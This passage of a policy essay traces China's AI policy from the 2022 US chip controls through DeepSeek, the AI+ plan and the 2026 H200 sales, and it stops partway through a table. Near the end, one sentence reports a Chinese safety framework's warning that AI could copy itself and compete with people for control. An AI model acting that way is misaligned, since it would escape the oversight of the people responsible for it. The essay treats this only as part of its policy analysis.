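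A fixed limit on the performance of exported chips becomes stricter as the best chips improve. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit computing power of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.4 years. They put the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips at 23.6 times under the limits in force before a later relaxation.

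The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that in December 2024 it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory itself, added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls and listed 140 more companies and other organisations. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips or computing power through other countries. The rule exempted 18 close partners, capped the computing power that companies could take to most other countries, and kept the presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. The Trump administration cancelled the rule that May.

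### How Chinese companies got chips anyway

The Bureau began enforcing its main rules before the public comment period ended, partly to prevent stockpiling, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* by GAO, Congress's auditing office. But officials had begun drafting the first rule in spring 2022, and the restrictions on Huawei had been a warning years earlier. CSIS reported in 2022 that China was already buying chipmaking equipment far beyond normal demand. American exports of this equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to Congressional Research Service figures, which exclude sales through third countries. A congressional committee later found that five restricted Chinese companies were the toolmakers' top customers from 2022 to 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The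 committee also complained that toolmakers outside the United States faced looser rules than American ones. Its finding about the five companies seriously weakens CSIS's defence of the policy, which relied on Chinese factories not getting the tools.

Much of the rest was legal. Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800 for about a year, and then the H20. The Bureau also granted many licences, reportedly approving more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, although companies don't always ship everything a licence allows. In 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone brand to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. The Bureau never put Honor on its list, so Honor could buy American technology again.

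Smugglers brought in restricted chips through third countries, in quantities that are hard to estimate. In the largest known evasion, a shell company ordered chips from TSMC and passed over two million of them to Huawei for its Ascend AI processors. In November 2024 Washington ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips to Chinese customers, and in May 2025 the Bureau concluded that Huawei had developed the Ascend series in violation of American rules.

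Singer and Sheehan conclude that the controls did only modest harm at first because of the stockpiles and the chips Nvidia designed for China. But nobody in Beijing could know this in late 2022, when the controls looked like a possible threat to the survival of Chinese AI, so any response at that time was based on the damage officials expected.

### The generative AI rules

In April 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, responded to ChatGPT by publishing draft rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The rules required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs. No company could have complied, because a language model produces text from statistical patterns and its developer cannot guarantee that every answer is true.

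Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing changes to particular clauses. Baidu, which had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to a limited group of users only a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Later in April, in a summary of its meeting on the economy, the Politburo told officials to take the development of *tongyong* AI seriously and to guard against risks. *Tongyong* is the ambiguous word used in the 2017 plan.

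The final rules came out in July and included many of the scholars' suggestions. They asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, not to guarantee it, and they did not apply to systems not offered to the public. Companies still had to register their services and pass security checks, and a body that writes technical standards for the regulator later specified what those checks involved. The number of generative AI services filed with the regulator rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. The government also put off its plans for a comprehensive AI law.

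These events test Singer and Sheehan's theory that Beijing loosens its rules when it feels technologically weak. The theory fits the strictness of the rules fairly well, since the final version was much milder than the draft. But Chinese chatbot developers faced more regulation at the end of 2023 than a year earlier, as we would expect if governments regulate a technology once people start using it. It seems most likely that new uses of AI prompt new rules, and that how strict those rules are depends partly on how far behind Beijing thinks it is.

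Regulators may also have felt able to relax for a simpler reason. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot answers one person at a time. A forbidden answer about Taiwan or the Tiananmen protests reaches one user, while a viral post can reach millions. If officials came to consider chatbots less dangerous than social media, they would have seen little risk in softer rules.

### New roles for the planners and the Party

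The economic planners gained influence at the regulator's expense. The leadership quietly gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy, and the NDRC was the second of seven signatories to the July rules, after the Cyberspace Administration. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order of signatories affects budgets and careers. The NDRC also promoted a new kind of review that required officials to assess a proposed regulation's effect on the economy, including business confidence, before issuing it.

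In the same year the Party set up the Central Science and Technology Commission under Ding Xuexiang. Many observers saw it as a response to tension with the United States and an attempt to make China less dependent on foreign technology. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) compares it to the Party's direct command of weapons science under Mao, when a special commission founded in 1962 oversaw the nuclear, missile and satellite programmes. The paper also links the new commission to what officials call the new nationwide system, which concentrates state, company and research resources on chosen technologies.

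Little of the commission's visible work concerned AI. Goodrich found that it had approved a national project on deep mining and that its office had approved a laboratory for very deep oil drilling. Provincial commissions focused most on overcoming bottlenecks in core technologies. Cheung counts about two dozen research consortia under the nationwide system, in fields such as industrial software, machine tools, new materials and computing networks. Central state-owned enterprises lead the consortia, while private companies such as Alibaba and Baidu built most of China's best-known AI models. The commission's public record suggests a campaign for self-reliance across many technologies.

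The term AI+ also dates from this period. Premier Li Qiang used it in his annual report to the legislature in March 2024. Singer and Sheehan date the announcement of AI+ to the Central Economic Work Conference, the leadership's year-end meeting on the economy, that year. Both the name and the approach came from the earlier Internet+ campaign. AI+ had no detailed plan until 2025.

### ChatGPT, the chip controls or the economy?

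Singer and Sheehan describe both technological competition and economic need as pressures, but do not say how much each contributed. The economic pressure was severe. Large protests against pandemic lockdowns broke out in November 2022, property investment fell by about 10 percent, and some local governments could not pay salaries. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, after which the government stopped publishing the figure for a time.

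When the Cyberspace Administration issued its draft rules in April 2023, the chip controls were six months old, ChatGPT had been out for more than four months, and the economy had been weak for a year. The regulator still wrote rules that nobody could obey, so none of these pressures alone had changed its habits. Between April and July, companies and scholars complained, the Politburo told officials to take AI seriously, and youth unemployment kept rising. The complaints explain why particular clauses changed. It is less clear why the regulator listened, since it had readily imposed burdens on companies in 2021. The weak economy is probably a large part of the reason, because the NDRC's new reviews covered regulations in every field, including many unrelated to ChatGPT.

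The American controls explain China's growing effort on chips better than they explain its AI policy. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that the controls led China to expand chip subsidies that already existed. Cheung's account also dates the start of the effort to before the controls. In 2018 a newspaper close to the science ministry published a series on 35 technologies that foreigners could cut off, including chips and the machines that print them. Washington began pressing the Dutch over ASML that same year. The October 2022 rules added urgency to a policy that earlier American pressure had encouraged.

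ChatGPT's clearest effect was on what Chinese officials chose to work on. Before its release, Chinese AI policy dealt mostly with cameras, recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Afterwards, the government had rules for generative AI within eight months and a new agency to coordinate AI policy. Beijing would probably have taken both steps even without the chip controls, but it is very unlikely to have taken either without ChatGPT.

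### Where AI ranked by the end of 2024

China's leaders gave AI some attention in these years, but less than the scale of the shock might suggest. The Politburo held no study session on AI in 2023, and the April 2023 instruction was a short passage in a summary about the economy. In July 2024 a plenum of the Central Committee, the Party's main meeting on economic policy in that five-year term, called for a system to supervise AI safety. AI therefore appeared in one of the Party's most important documents, but in a passage about its dangers.

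The institutional evidence is mixed. A powerful planning agency took over coordination, a step up from the science ministry's office of 2017. But the leadership never announced the change, and the only new commission headed by a Standing Committee member had a much broader remit than AI.

State funding still favoured chips. In 2024 the Big Fund raised a third round of $47.5 billion, according to Caixin Global, roughly as much as its first two rounds combined. If the fund helped Chinese factories make better chips, AI companies would benefit, but so would makers of cars, phones and weapons. The central government announced no comparable fund for AI in this period.

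The softened rules are the best evidence that AI had become a higher priority, as measured by what the leaders would sacrifice for it. The regulator gave up some control over what AI systems might produce so that companies could build them. This was a real concession for a Party that cares so much about controlling information, but a small one, since companies still had to keep forbidden subjects out of their chatbots' answers. The leaders were also loosening policy towards business generally, so AI may not have received special treatment.

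AI+ was the clearest sign that the leaders wanted AI put to work in existing industries. The mention of AGI in the April 2023 summary could mean they had begun to care about it, but they attached no budget or target to it. AI+ also gave officials across the country a slogan for their own projects. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan still called it a "policy meme" because no ministry yet had specific tasks to carry out under it.

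## 2025: DeepSeek, the Politburo session and the dispute over AGI

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company funded entirely by its parent, High-Flyer, released R1, an open-weight language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. TechRadar reports that DeepSeek had produced a model comparable to the leading American ones with roughly an eleventh of the computing power. The government had not given DeepSeek a leading role, as it had Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba.

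American policymakers and commentators widely called R1 a Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957. A writer in American Affairs, a policy journal, recalls this reaction and thinks it overstated DeepSeek's technical advances. The exaggeration may have helped DeepSeek's standing with China's leaders. Chinese officials had feared since 2022 that American chip controls would cripple Chinese AI, and now a Chinese model had alarmed Americans. According to TechRadar, DeepSeek's success strengthened Beijing's belief that better software could make up for missing chips. Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) credits DeepSeek with pushing AI to the top of the technology agenda. Neither TechRadar nor Trivium has inside evidence of what the leaders thought, but the leaders did act quickly.

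Within weeks DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi, who met him in February along with the heads of other private technology companies. ChinaTalk discusses the February meeting in a staged debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doubts it. The Skeptic concedes that the state media coverage was a clear signal that the crackdown on technology companies was over, but notes that the most prestigious seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. The Skeptic also argues that an invitation doesn't guarantee lasting support, since Li Keqiang, then premier, courted Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013 and this did not protect Alibaba later. The Believer replies that Huawei designs China's AI chips, so its good seat may also have been about AI.

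Liang's meeting with Li Qiang is somewhat better evidence, because a document followed it. The two men reportedly discussed the premier's annual report to the legislature. The finished report referred to wide use of large models, phones and computers with AI built in, and AI+, which had already been in the previous year's report. It did not call for a push towards AGI, whether or not Liang asked for one.

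In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China also promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years in loans, equity, bonds, insurance and leasing. Officials from all the main ministries attended the announcement. A programme that large probably took longer to prepare than the few weeks since DeepSeek's releases, so DeepSeek may not have prompted it. The sum also covers chips, data, robotics, new materials and several other industries, and companies will have to repay much of it.

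These months fit poorly with Singer and Sheehan's theory that Beijing tightens its control over companies when it feels technologically strong. DeepSeek made the leaders more confident about AI, yet Xi courted private companies. One explanation is that the economy was still weak and the leaders needed private investment. Another is that one good model had not made them feel technologically strong, and Xi's remarks two months later support this.

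### The study session of April 2025

On 25 April the Politburo held its second study session on AI. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk notes that the date would fit a response to DeepSeek if the organisers began work in January and took a few months to prepare. But the writer also notes that the session came about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and that the 2018 session came a similar time after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The Party may take that long to respond to a foreign breakthrough. DeepSeek seems the likelier trigger, though the timing fits both explanations.

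The official summary is Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), which CSET translated. DigiChina translated the 2018 summary, so it is possible to compare the two:

| Subject | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline message | Leadership, planning, clear tasks | Self-reliance and a focus on applications |
| Core technologies | China should hold them in its own hands | The same, with high-end chips and basic software named |
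| Basic theory | Scientists should enter the "no man's land" | Breakthroughs are necessary for winning an advantage |
| Organisation | Research guided by demand and driven by the market | The new nationwide system, with companies leading joint research |
| Risks | Analyse and prevent potential risks | "Unprecedented" risks that need monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Other countries | Nothing on cooperation | Help for developing countries and common global rules |

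In both years Xi wanted China to control its core technologies, but in 2025 he was more specific about which ones. He also admitted that China still had "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies. That sentence is in Xinhua's Chinese summary and in the translation that CSIS published alongside it, but CSET's translation lacks it and so makes Xi seem more satisfied with China's progress than he was. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the session, Paul Triolo of Asia Society calls the passage on chips a direct response to what the leaders probably saw as an existential threat of falling behind.

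The 2018 summary does not mention the new nationwide system. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who also wrote for the DigiChina forum, understands it as the government organising and supporting work while accepting that the market delivers breakthroughs. This is more modest than the Manhattan Project, the crash programme that built the atomic bomb, which an American reader may think of. The rest of the 2025 summary favours Loke's reading, since Xi wanted companies to lead the joint work with universities and institutes. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* calls this the first time the top leaders had explicitly endorsed that approach, after years of reliance on universities and state institutes.

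ChinaTalk takes the new prominence of applications to mean that Xi cared more about spreading existing technology than about inventing new technology. That may be right, but the 2018 summary contains more about applications, including a long list of uses from schools to policing. In 2025 Xi first called for breakthroughs in theory, then spoke in general terms about upgrading traditional industries and speeding up scientific research. The change matters because officials pay attention to headlines, but it is weak evidence that Xi had turned away from frontier research.

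Xi's remarks on risk were the clearest departure from earlier statements. Concordia AI, a consultancy that works on AI safety in China, told DigiChina that Chinese leaders had never before called the risks of AI "unprecedented", and that summaries of this kind usually give safety a sentence or two rather than a whole paragraph. It added that Chinese guidelines from 2021 and the national emergency plan of February 2025 had already described similar monitoring and response systems. Xi did not name any specific dangers. He could have been thinking of political content on chatbots, mass unemployment or machines that escape control.

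Helen Toner of CSET noted that the summary didn't mention language models, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), AGI or superintelligence. She also thought the choice of lecturer showed little interest in these subjects, since Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University is an older specialist in computer vision. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, draws almost the opposite conclusion. Zheng thinks of AGI as a machine that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world, and Qian calls his lecture the most direct example of AGI-minded scientists gaining influence at the top. The choice of Zheng is probably significant, since the organisers pick lecturers who will say what Xi expects. But Zheng also works on robots and founded a competition for self-driving cars, and Beijing wants both technologies for ordinary industrial reasons,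 so his selection may not reflect an interest in AGI.

The session is good evidence that Xi was paying attention to AI. He had gone more than six years without a major statement on the subject, but between February and the end of April he met the technology executives, chaired the session and visited an AI hub in Shanghai.

### The AI+ plan and its 90 percent target

In August 2025 the State Council (2025) turned AI+ from a slogan into a plan, dated 21 August and published five days later. It covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* points out that ten years earlier AI had been only the last of eleven areas in the Internet+ plan. Under the new plan, AI would breed crops, teach students, comfort the elderly, help doctors with diagnoses and check bids for public contracts.

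| Year | Adoption rate of new smart devices and AI agents | Other goals |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Over 70 percent | AI broadly integrated with the six fields, fast growth in the core industries |
| 2030 | Over 90 percent | The "intelligent economy" is a major source of growth |
| 2035 | No figure | China has fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society |

The State Council wrote that the adoption rate of "new generation smart terminal devices" and agents would pass 70 percent by 2027 and, in a separate clause, that AI would be integrated with six fields. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) correctly attaches the figure to the devices and agents. *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, instead reports that AI applications "in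 six priority areas" will have more than 70 percent adoption by 2027. It is easy to make a similar mistake with the 90 percent and read it as the share of the economy that will use AI.

The Chinese text uses the same term, *yingyong pujilü*, for the 2027 and 2030 targets, although CSET's translators wrote "penetration rate" for one and "adoption rate" for the other. *Pujilü* is the ordinary word for how widely people have something, such as a phone or an internet connection. The State Council put "and so on" after the devices and agents, which leaves room for other products. Elsewhere, the plan lists connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables as examples of smart terminals. It does not specify whether the rate refers to people, households or companies, or how often somebody must use an agent to count.

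The target could therefore be much easier to reach than it sounds. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China might get most of the way there as people replace their old phones, even if many factories didn't change how they work. The figure doesn't prove that Beijing plans to automate 90 percent of the economy by 2030.

AI+ now had numerical targets that officials could report on to Beijing, and local officials tried to beat the national figure. In December 2025 the government of Chongqing, one of China's largest municipalities, promised to pass 70 percent in 2026, a year ahead of the national date, and 80 percent in 2027. In July 2026 Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeated the 90 percent target for 2030 and added a target of 250 billion yuan for the city's core AI industries. Ministries also wrote follow-up plans. Under the one for factories,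 *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, officials are to select 1,000 benchmark companies.

The State Council also called for frontier research, including work on basic theory, new model architectures, AI chips and very large computing clusters, and it wanted talented researchers to explore "uncharted territories". It set no dates or numerical targets for any of these requests. It expected AI to create some jobs and threaten others, and asked for retraining and for more innovation in fields that employ many people. A government that expected machines to do most human work within a few years would probably have treated job losses as a much larger problem.

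### What "racing to AGI" means

American officials and companies often describe the United States and China as racing to build AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls this story powerful but misleading. Matthew Johnson, who wrote the Jamestown Foundation analysis discussed earlier, thinks AGI is a top-priority project of the Party.

The dispute arises partly because "AGI-pilled" combines several claims. Chinese leaders might want AGI eventually without expecting it soon, or expect it soon without committing enough money and chips to count as racing. ChinaTalk's demanding definition requires believing that AI will probably surpass people in essentially all fields within years, and that this justifies very large investments now. Johnson's claim is weaker in one respect. He argues that the leaders treat AGI as attainable and necessary, but does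 not show that they expect it by any particular date.

Johnson's best point is that Beijing is pursuing both frontier research and applications. In his account they support each other, because applications bring growth and legitimacy while frontier research keeps China independent. The April summary contains both, but the two sides have quoted different parts of it. Rinehart's (2025) article for the American Enterprise Institute, *China's AI Strategy: Adoption Over AGI*, quotes the passages on industry, international cooperation and policy support at length, but not the one on basic theory and chips. Johnson quotes the call for theory and chips in his main text and puts the passage on industrial integration in a footnote. The summary as a whole supports Johnson against the view that Xi cares only about applications. It does not show that Xi had AGI in mind, because better theory and chips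 are useful for every kind of AI.

The documents do not support some of Johnson's other evidence. He writes that the AI+ plan urged companies to become "AI-native", with operations rooted in general intelligence, but the State Council's text describes companies whose architecture and operations are based on AI, without the word "general". He also cites the industry ministry's June 2025 call for "general large models" in manufacturing. These are models that can do many tasks, like the ones behind ordinary chatbots. Qian notes that the five-year plan of March 2026 lists general-purpose large models separately from exploring paths to AGI. If the government distinguishes the two, the ministry's call for general large models was not a reference to AGI.

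The sceptics also rely on a weak piece of textual evidence. The Politburo's mention of *tongyong* AI in April 2023 was ambiguous, and ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites a later article in the Party newspaper, People's Daily, as proof that the leaders meant only systems that can do several tasks. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) cites the same article for the same purpose, but quotes enough of it to raise a doubt. The article equates *tongyong* AI with "strong AI" and describes a system that generalises as a human does, recalls related experience and solves new problems creatively, which is close to what many Americans mean by AGI. It also describes the technology as being in its early stages, which supports the sceptics' view of timing but not their reading of the term.

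The government's actions under the heading of AGI are better evidence in this dispute than the wording of a few phrases, and they favour the sceptics. According to ChinaTalk, the AI megaproject that followed the 2017 plan spent about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. After the 2023 Politburo meeting, the industry ministry made AGI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described were to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips each by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

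RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also finds that the leaders want AI for economic development and military strength, and that discussion in Beijing is less abstract than in Washington. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) still places the emphasis on wide domestic use that officials can monitor and steer. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said in early 2025 that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition" in AI. This is diplomatic language and weak evidence on its own, as the Believer says, but it is consistent with the budgets.

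### Local governments and state institutes

Johnson's strongest examples of official support for AGI come from cities and provinces. One is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the education ministry also backs. Its stated task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, and its director, Zhu Songchun, previously researched computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023 the Beijing city government promised to fund research on large models and explore new paths to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems. In April 2025 Shanghai set out a programme with five branches, including embodied, spatial and brain-inspired intelligence. Chongqing has an institute for general AI, and Chan reports that a leading university in Hefei recently opened another.

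These institutions do conduct research on general intelligence, so the phrase is not a mistranslation in their case. But most of the local policies appear to be about AI more broadly. The Beijing measures also cover medicine, finance, government services and self-driving cars. The "general AI" competitions that Johnson describes in Anhui province and Inner Mongolia were both contests for applications. Chan finds that local documents use "AI" and "general AI" almost interchangeably, with the same support for computing, data and models under either name.

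Local officials also have reasons to use a fashionable term like AGI, so official documents can overstate how much a city cares about it. Provinces compete for companies and for approval from above, and Trivium predicted after the April session that overenthusiastic officials would back local champions with little thought for their long-term prospects. According to Qian, state-backed researchers interpret AI+ creatively to justify work aimed at AGI, for example on agents or AI for science, so grant applications can understate a laboratory's interest in AGI.

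### The laboratories

The company laboratories are the most openly committed to AGI. Liang of DeepSeek said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. In a September 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and only a first step towards AI that surpasses people and improves itself. Tencent hired the researcher Yao Shunyu from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, and NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push* quotes him as saying he wants to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China. But Baidu's Robin Li has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

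Chan has not described the laboratories quite consistently. In February 2026 he wrote that many Chinese AI leaders talk about AGI openly and often. A month later, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he wrote that AGI was less discussed, with exceptions such as Liang and Wu. Both can be true if he was comparing Chinese companies with American ones in the later article, but the February description fits the quotations better.

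Chinese laboratories had far less money than their American rivals. Alibaba promised over 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. This was more than it had spent in the previous ten years. In 2024, Amazon's capital spending was $77.8 billion and Microsoft's was $75.6 billion, according to ChinaTalk. According to Brookings, the four largest American spenders plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. DeepSeek's founder complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns.

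The chip shortage may have influenced what Chinese researchers think AGI is. Many American laboratories expect AI to reach AGI by writing code and doing AI research, so that each model helps build the next. Qian finds that many Chinese scientists and executives favour a longer route through the physical world, in which robots act, observe the results and learn from them. Chips matter less on this route, so it suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. Qian does not think this preference is merely an excuse, since some of these scientists were working on robots in the 1980s.

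Chinese laboratories are nevertheless doing much of the same work as American ones. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its system had found over 100 new neural network designs in two days and that it fed records of its agents' work back into training. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as a purely commercial company, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither described this work as a route to AGI, so an analyst who searched Chinese documents for the term would miss both.

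This weakens the comforting conclusion, which some Americans draw from the sceptics' case, that China has little interest in frontier AI. In the summer of 2026, after the release of the models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, a writer in The Wire China called it a misconception that Beijing's emphasis on deployment showed a lack of interest in the frontier. The writer is right about the laboratories. Xi told companies to lead, so their ambitions shape what China builds whether or not he shares them. The new models are much weaker evidence that the leaders themselves care about the frontier, since they could welcome a strong model because it helps factories and exports.

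### Why the leaders might not hurry

At an event in Washington in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the American lead in AI had not already destabilised relations with China. If Xi believed what American laboratories say about AI transforming the economy, Krejsa said, he should find even a narrow lead nearly intolerable. Rinehart, who reports the question, replies that China is running a different race, to put AI to use throughout its economy. This does not answer the question, because a leader who expected AGI soon could not safely run a different race.

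Chan's answers are more helpful. Chinese officials seem unsure that today's methods will lead to AGI, and their documents include timetables for adopting AI but none for a sudden leap in capability. They treat AI as something like electricity or the internet, where the gains go to whoever uses it best. Many Chinese experts also assume that being second is tolerable. Yao argued at a conference in Beijing in early 2026 that once somebody has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. DeepSeek's success must have made this belief more attractive.

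Copying a proven path could be a serious mistake. If the first country with AI that improves itself pulls further ahead every month, catching up would take longer each time. Triolo thinks China's leaders were already worried about this in April 2025. He describes a growing sense in Beijing that the United States meant to reach AGI first and use it for a decisive strategic advantage. His reading and Chan's are both inferences from public statements, and members of the Politburo may differ in their views.

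In the 2025 edition of its AI safety framework, China's Cyberspace Administration warned that AI might undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", copy itself and compete with people for control, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). The warning shows that Chinese officials had heard of superintelligence and did not think it impossible. The Believer argues that nobody worries about such things without believing in transformative AI, but that seems too strong a conclusion, since regulators plan for many events that they think unlikely. Xi said in July 2026 that AI must stay under human control.

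### What a race would look like

Chan takes seriously the possibility that Beijing is racing toward AGI in secret. He argues that it would be unlikely to let companies and local governments talk about AGI so freely if it wanted to hide such a project. This is not very convincing, because a government can hide a project without restricting public discussion of the technology. A better argument is that a secret project on the American scale would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, many of which would have to come from companies that are already short of them. The Wire China saw no signs of a major investment in a project of this kind in 2025.

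Chan looks at actions that would be hard to hide, starting with whether the state gathers computing power in one place. ChinaTalk's Believer says that China lacks clusters of 100,000 chips only because American controls have kept the chips out. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but that they sat in small data centres and were often idle, which the controls cannot explain. China plans a national computing network, but the head of the National Data Administration describes it as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered resources. Chan found no sign that Beijing was taking over the data centres of Alibaba or Tencent.

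Open models also suggest that China's leaders do not think they are building a decisive weapon, since a state that thought so would not let companies publish it. In August 2025, the State Council encouraged universities to give students course credit for open-source work. This support for openness could change. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, notes that the laboratories reported no pressure to close their models, although Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting the best ones.

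These indicators measure urgency. A government that wanted AGI in fifteen or twenty years might also let companies publish their models, spread computing power widely and build up its own chip industry first. Chan's evidence is therefore strong against a sprint but does little to rule out a long-term ambition. Chan (2026) went further in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a committee of Congress in April 2026, saying that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". A month earlier, the five-year plan had called for exploring paths towards it. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that policymakers are not seeking AGI soon or above all other goals.

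His remaining indicator is whether Beijing buys every foreign chip it can get. China's leaders faced this choice in 2025 because Washington began to let some of Nvidia's chips back into the country.

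## 2025 and 2026: Washington reopens chip sales and Beijing discourages buying

The H20, which Nvidia designed in 2023 to comply with the American limits, was the first chip to return to sale. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even this chip to China, and sales stopped. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August it and Nvidia agreed that the government would take 15 percent of the proceeds. Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had published no regulation requiring the payment, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast for the quarter ending in October, but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth to China if "geopolitical" issues went away.

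Nvidia sold Chinese customers about $50 million worth of the chips, between 1 and 2.5 percent of what it had thought possible. In its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the company blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China for the lack of large orders.

China gave up fairly little by turning down the H20, a deliberately weakened chip for which Chinese companies were beginning to make rough equivalents. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own Zhenwu 810E chips, which are said to match the H20. Washington later offered a chip that no Chinese company could match, which was a much better test of Beijing's willingness to refuse American chips.

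### Washington offers the H200

In December 2025, a few weeks after meeting Xi in South Korea, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the Bureau of Industry and Security's measure of performance, more than three times the limit set in 2023, compared with about 2,400 for the H20.

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau published a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, the MI325X from Nvidia's American rival AMD, and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China must not reduce the factory capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, and an independent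 laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

The testing condition also lets Washington collect its money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips are subject to a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States for testing, before they go on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government preferred a charge on imports to the H20 arrangement.

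Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in January that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for them for months. He argues that Chinese customers who can buy American chips will depend on American technology, and that a ban forces Chinese rivals to improve. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared this approach to a drug dealer's, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, replied in January that China could not be made "addicted", because it would build its own chip industry whatever Washington sold. Huang and Amodei both have commercial interests, since Nvidia would gain the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that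 would use the chips.

Chinese officials could follow this debate as well as anyone. If they believed Huang, they had a good reason to turn his chips away.

### How many H200s reached China

According to CSIS, the Chinese government encouraged companies to boycott American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning to cap how many advanced AI chips they could import. CSIS also quotes an unnamed speaker saying that escaping the American "chokehold" matters more in the long run than "temporary advances", but this is weak evidence of what Xi or the Politburo thinks. The guidance fits an older policy. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

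By May 2026, months after the January rule, about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Kessler told Congress in mid-July that a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

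Beijing loosened its position that summer. The technology publication The Information reported in July that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. The officials wanted them to prioritize Chinese chips for inference, or running finished models. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

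The fullest account of what happened next is CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November that relies on unnamed people familiar with the trade. Together with records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the same month, it gives these figures:

| Step | Number of chips | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
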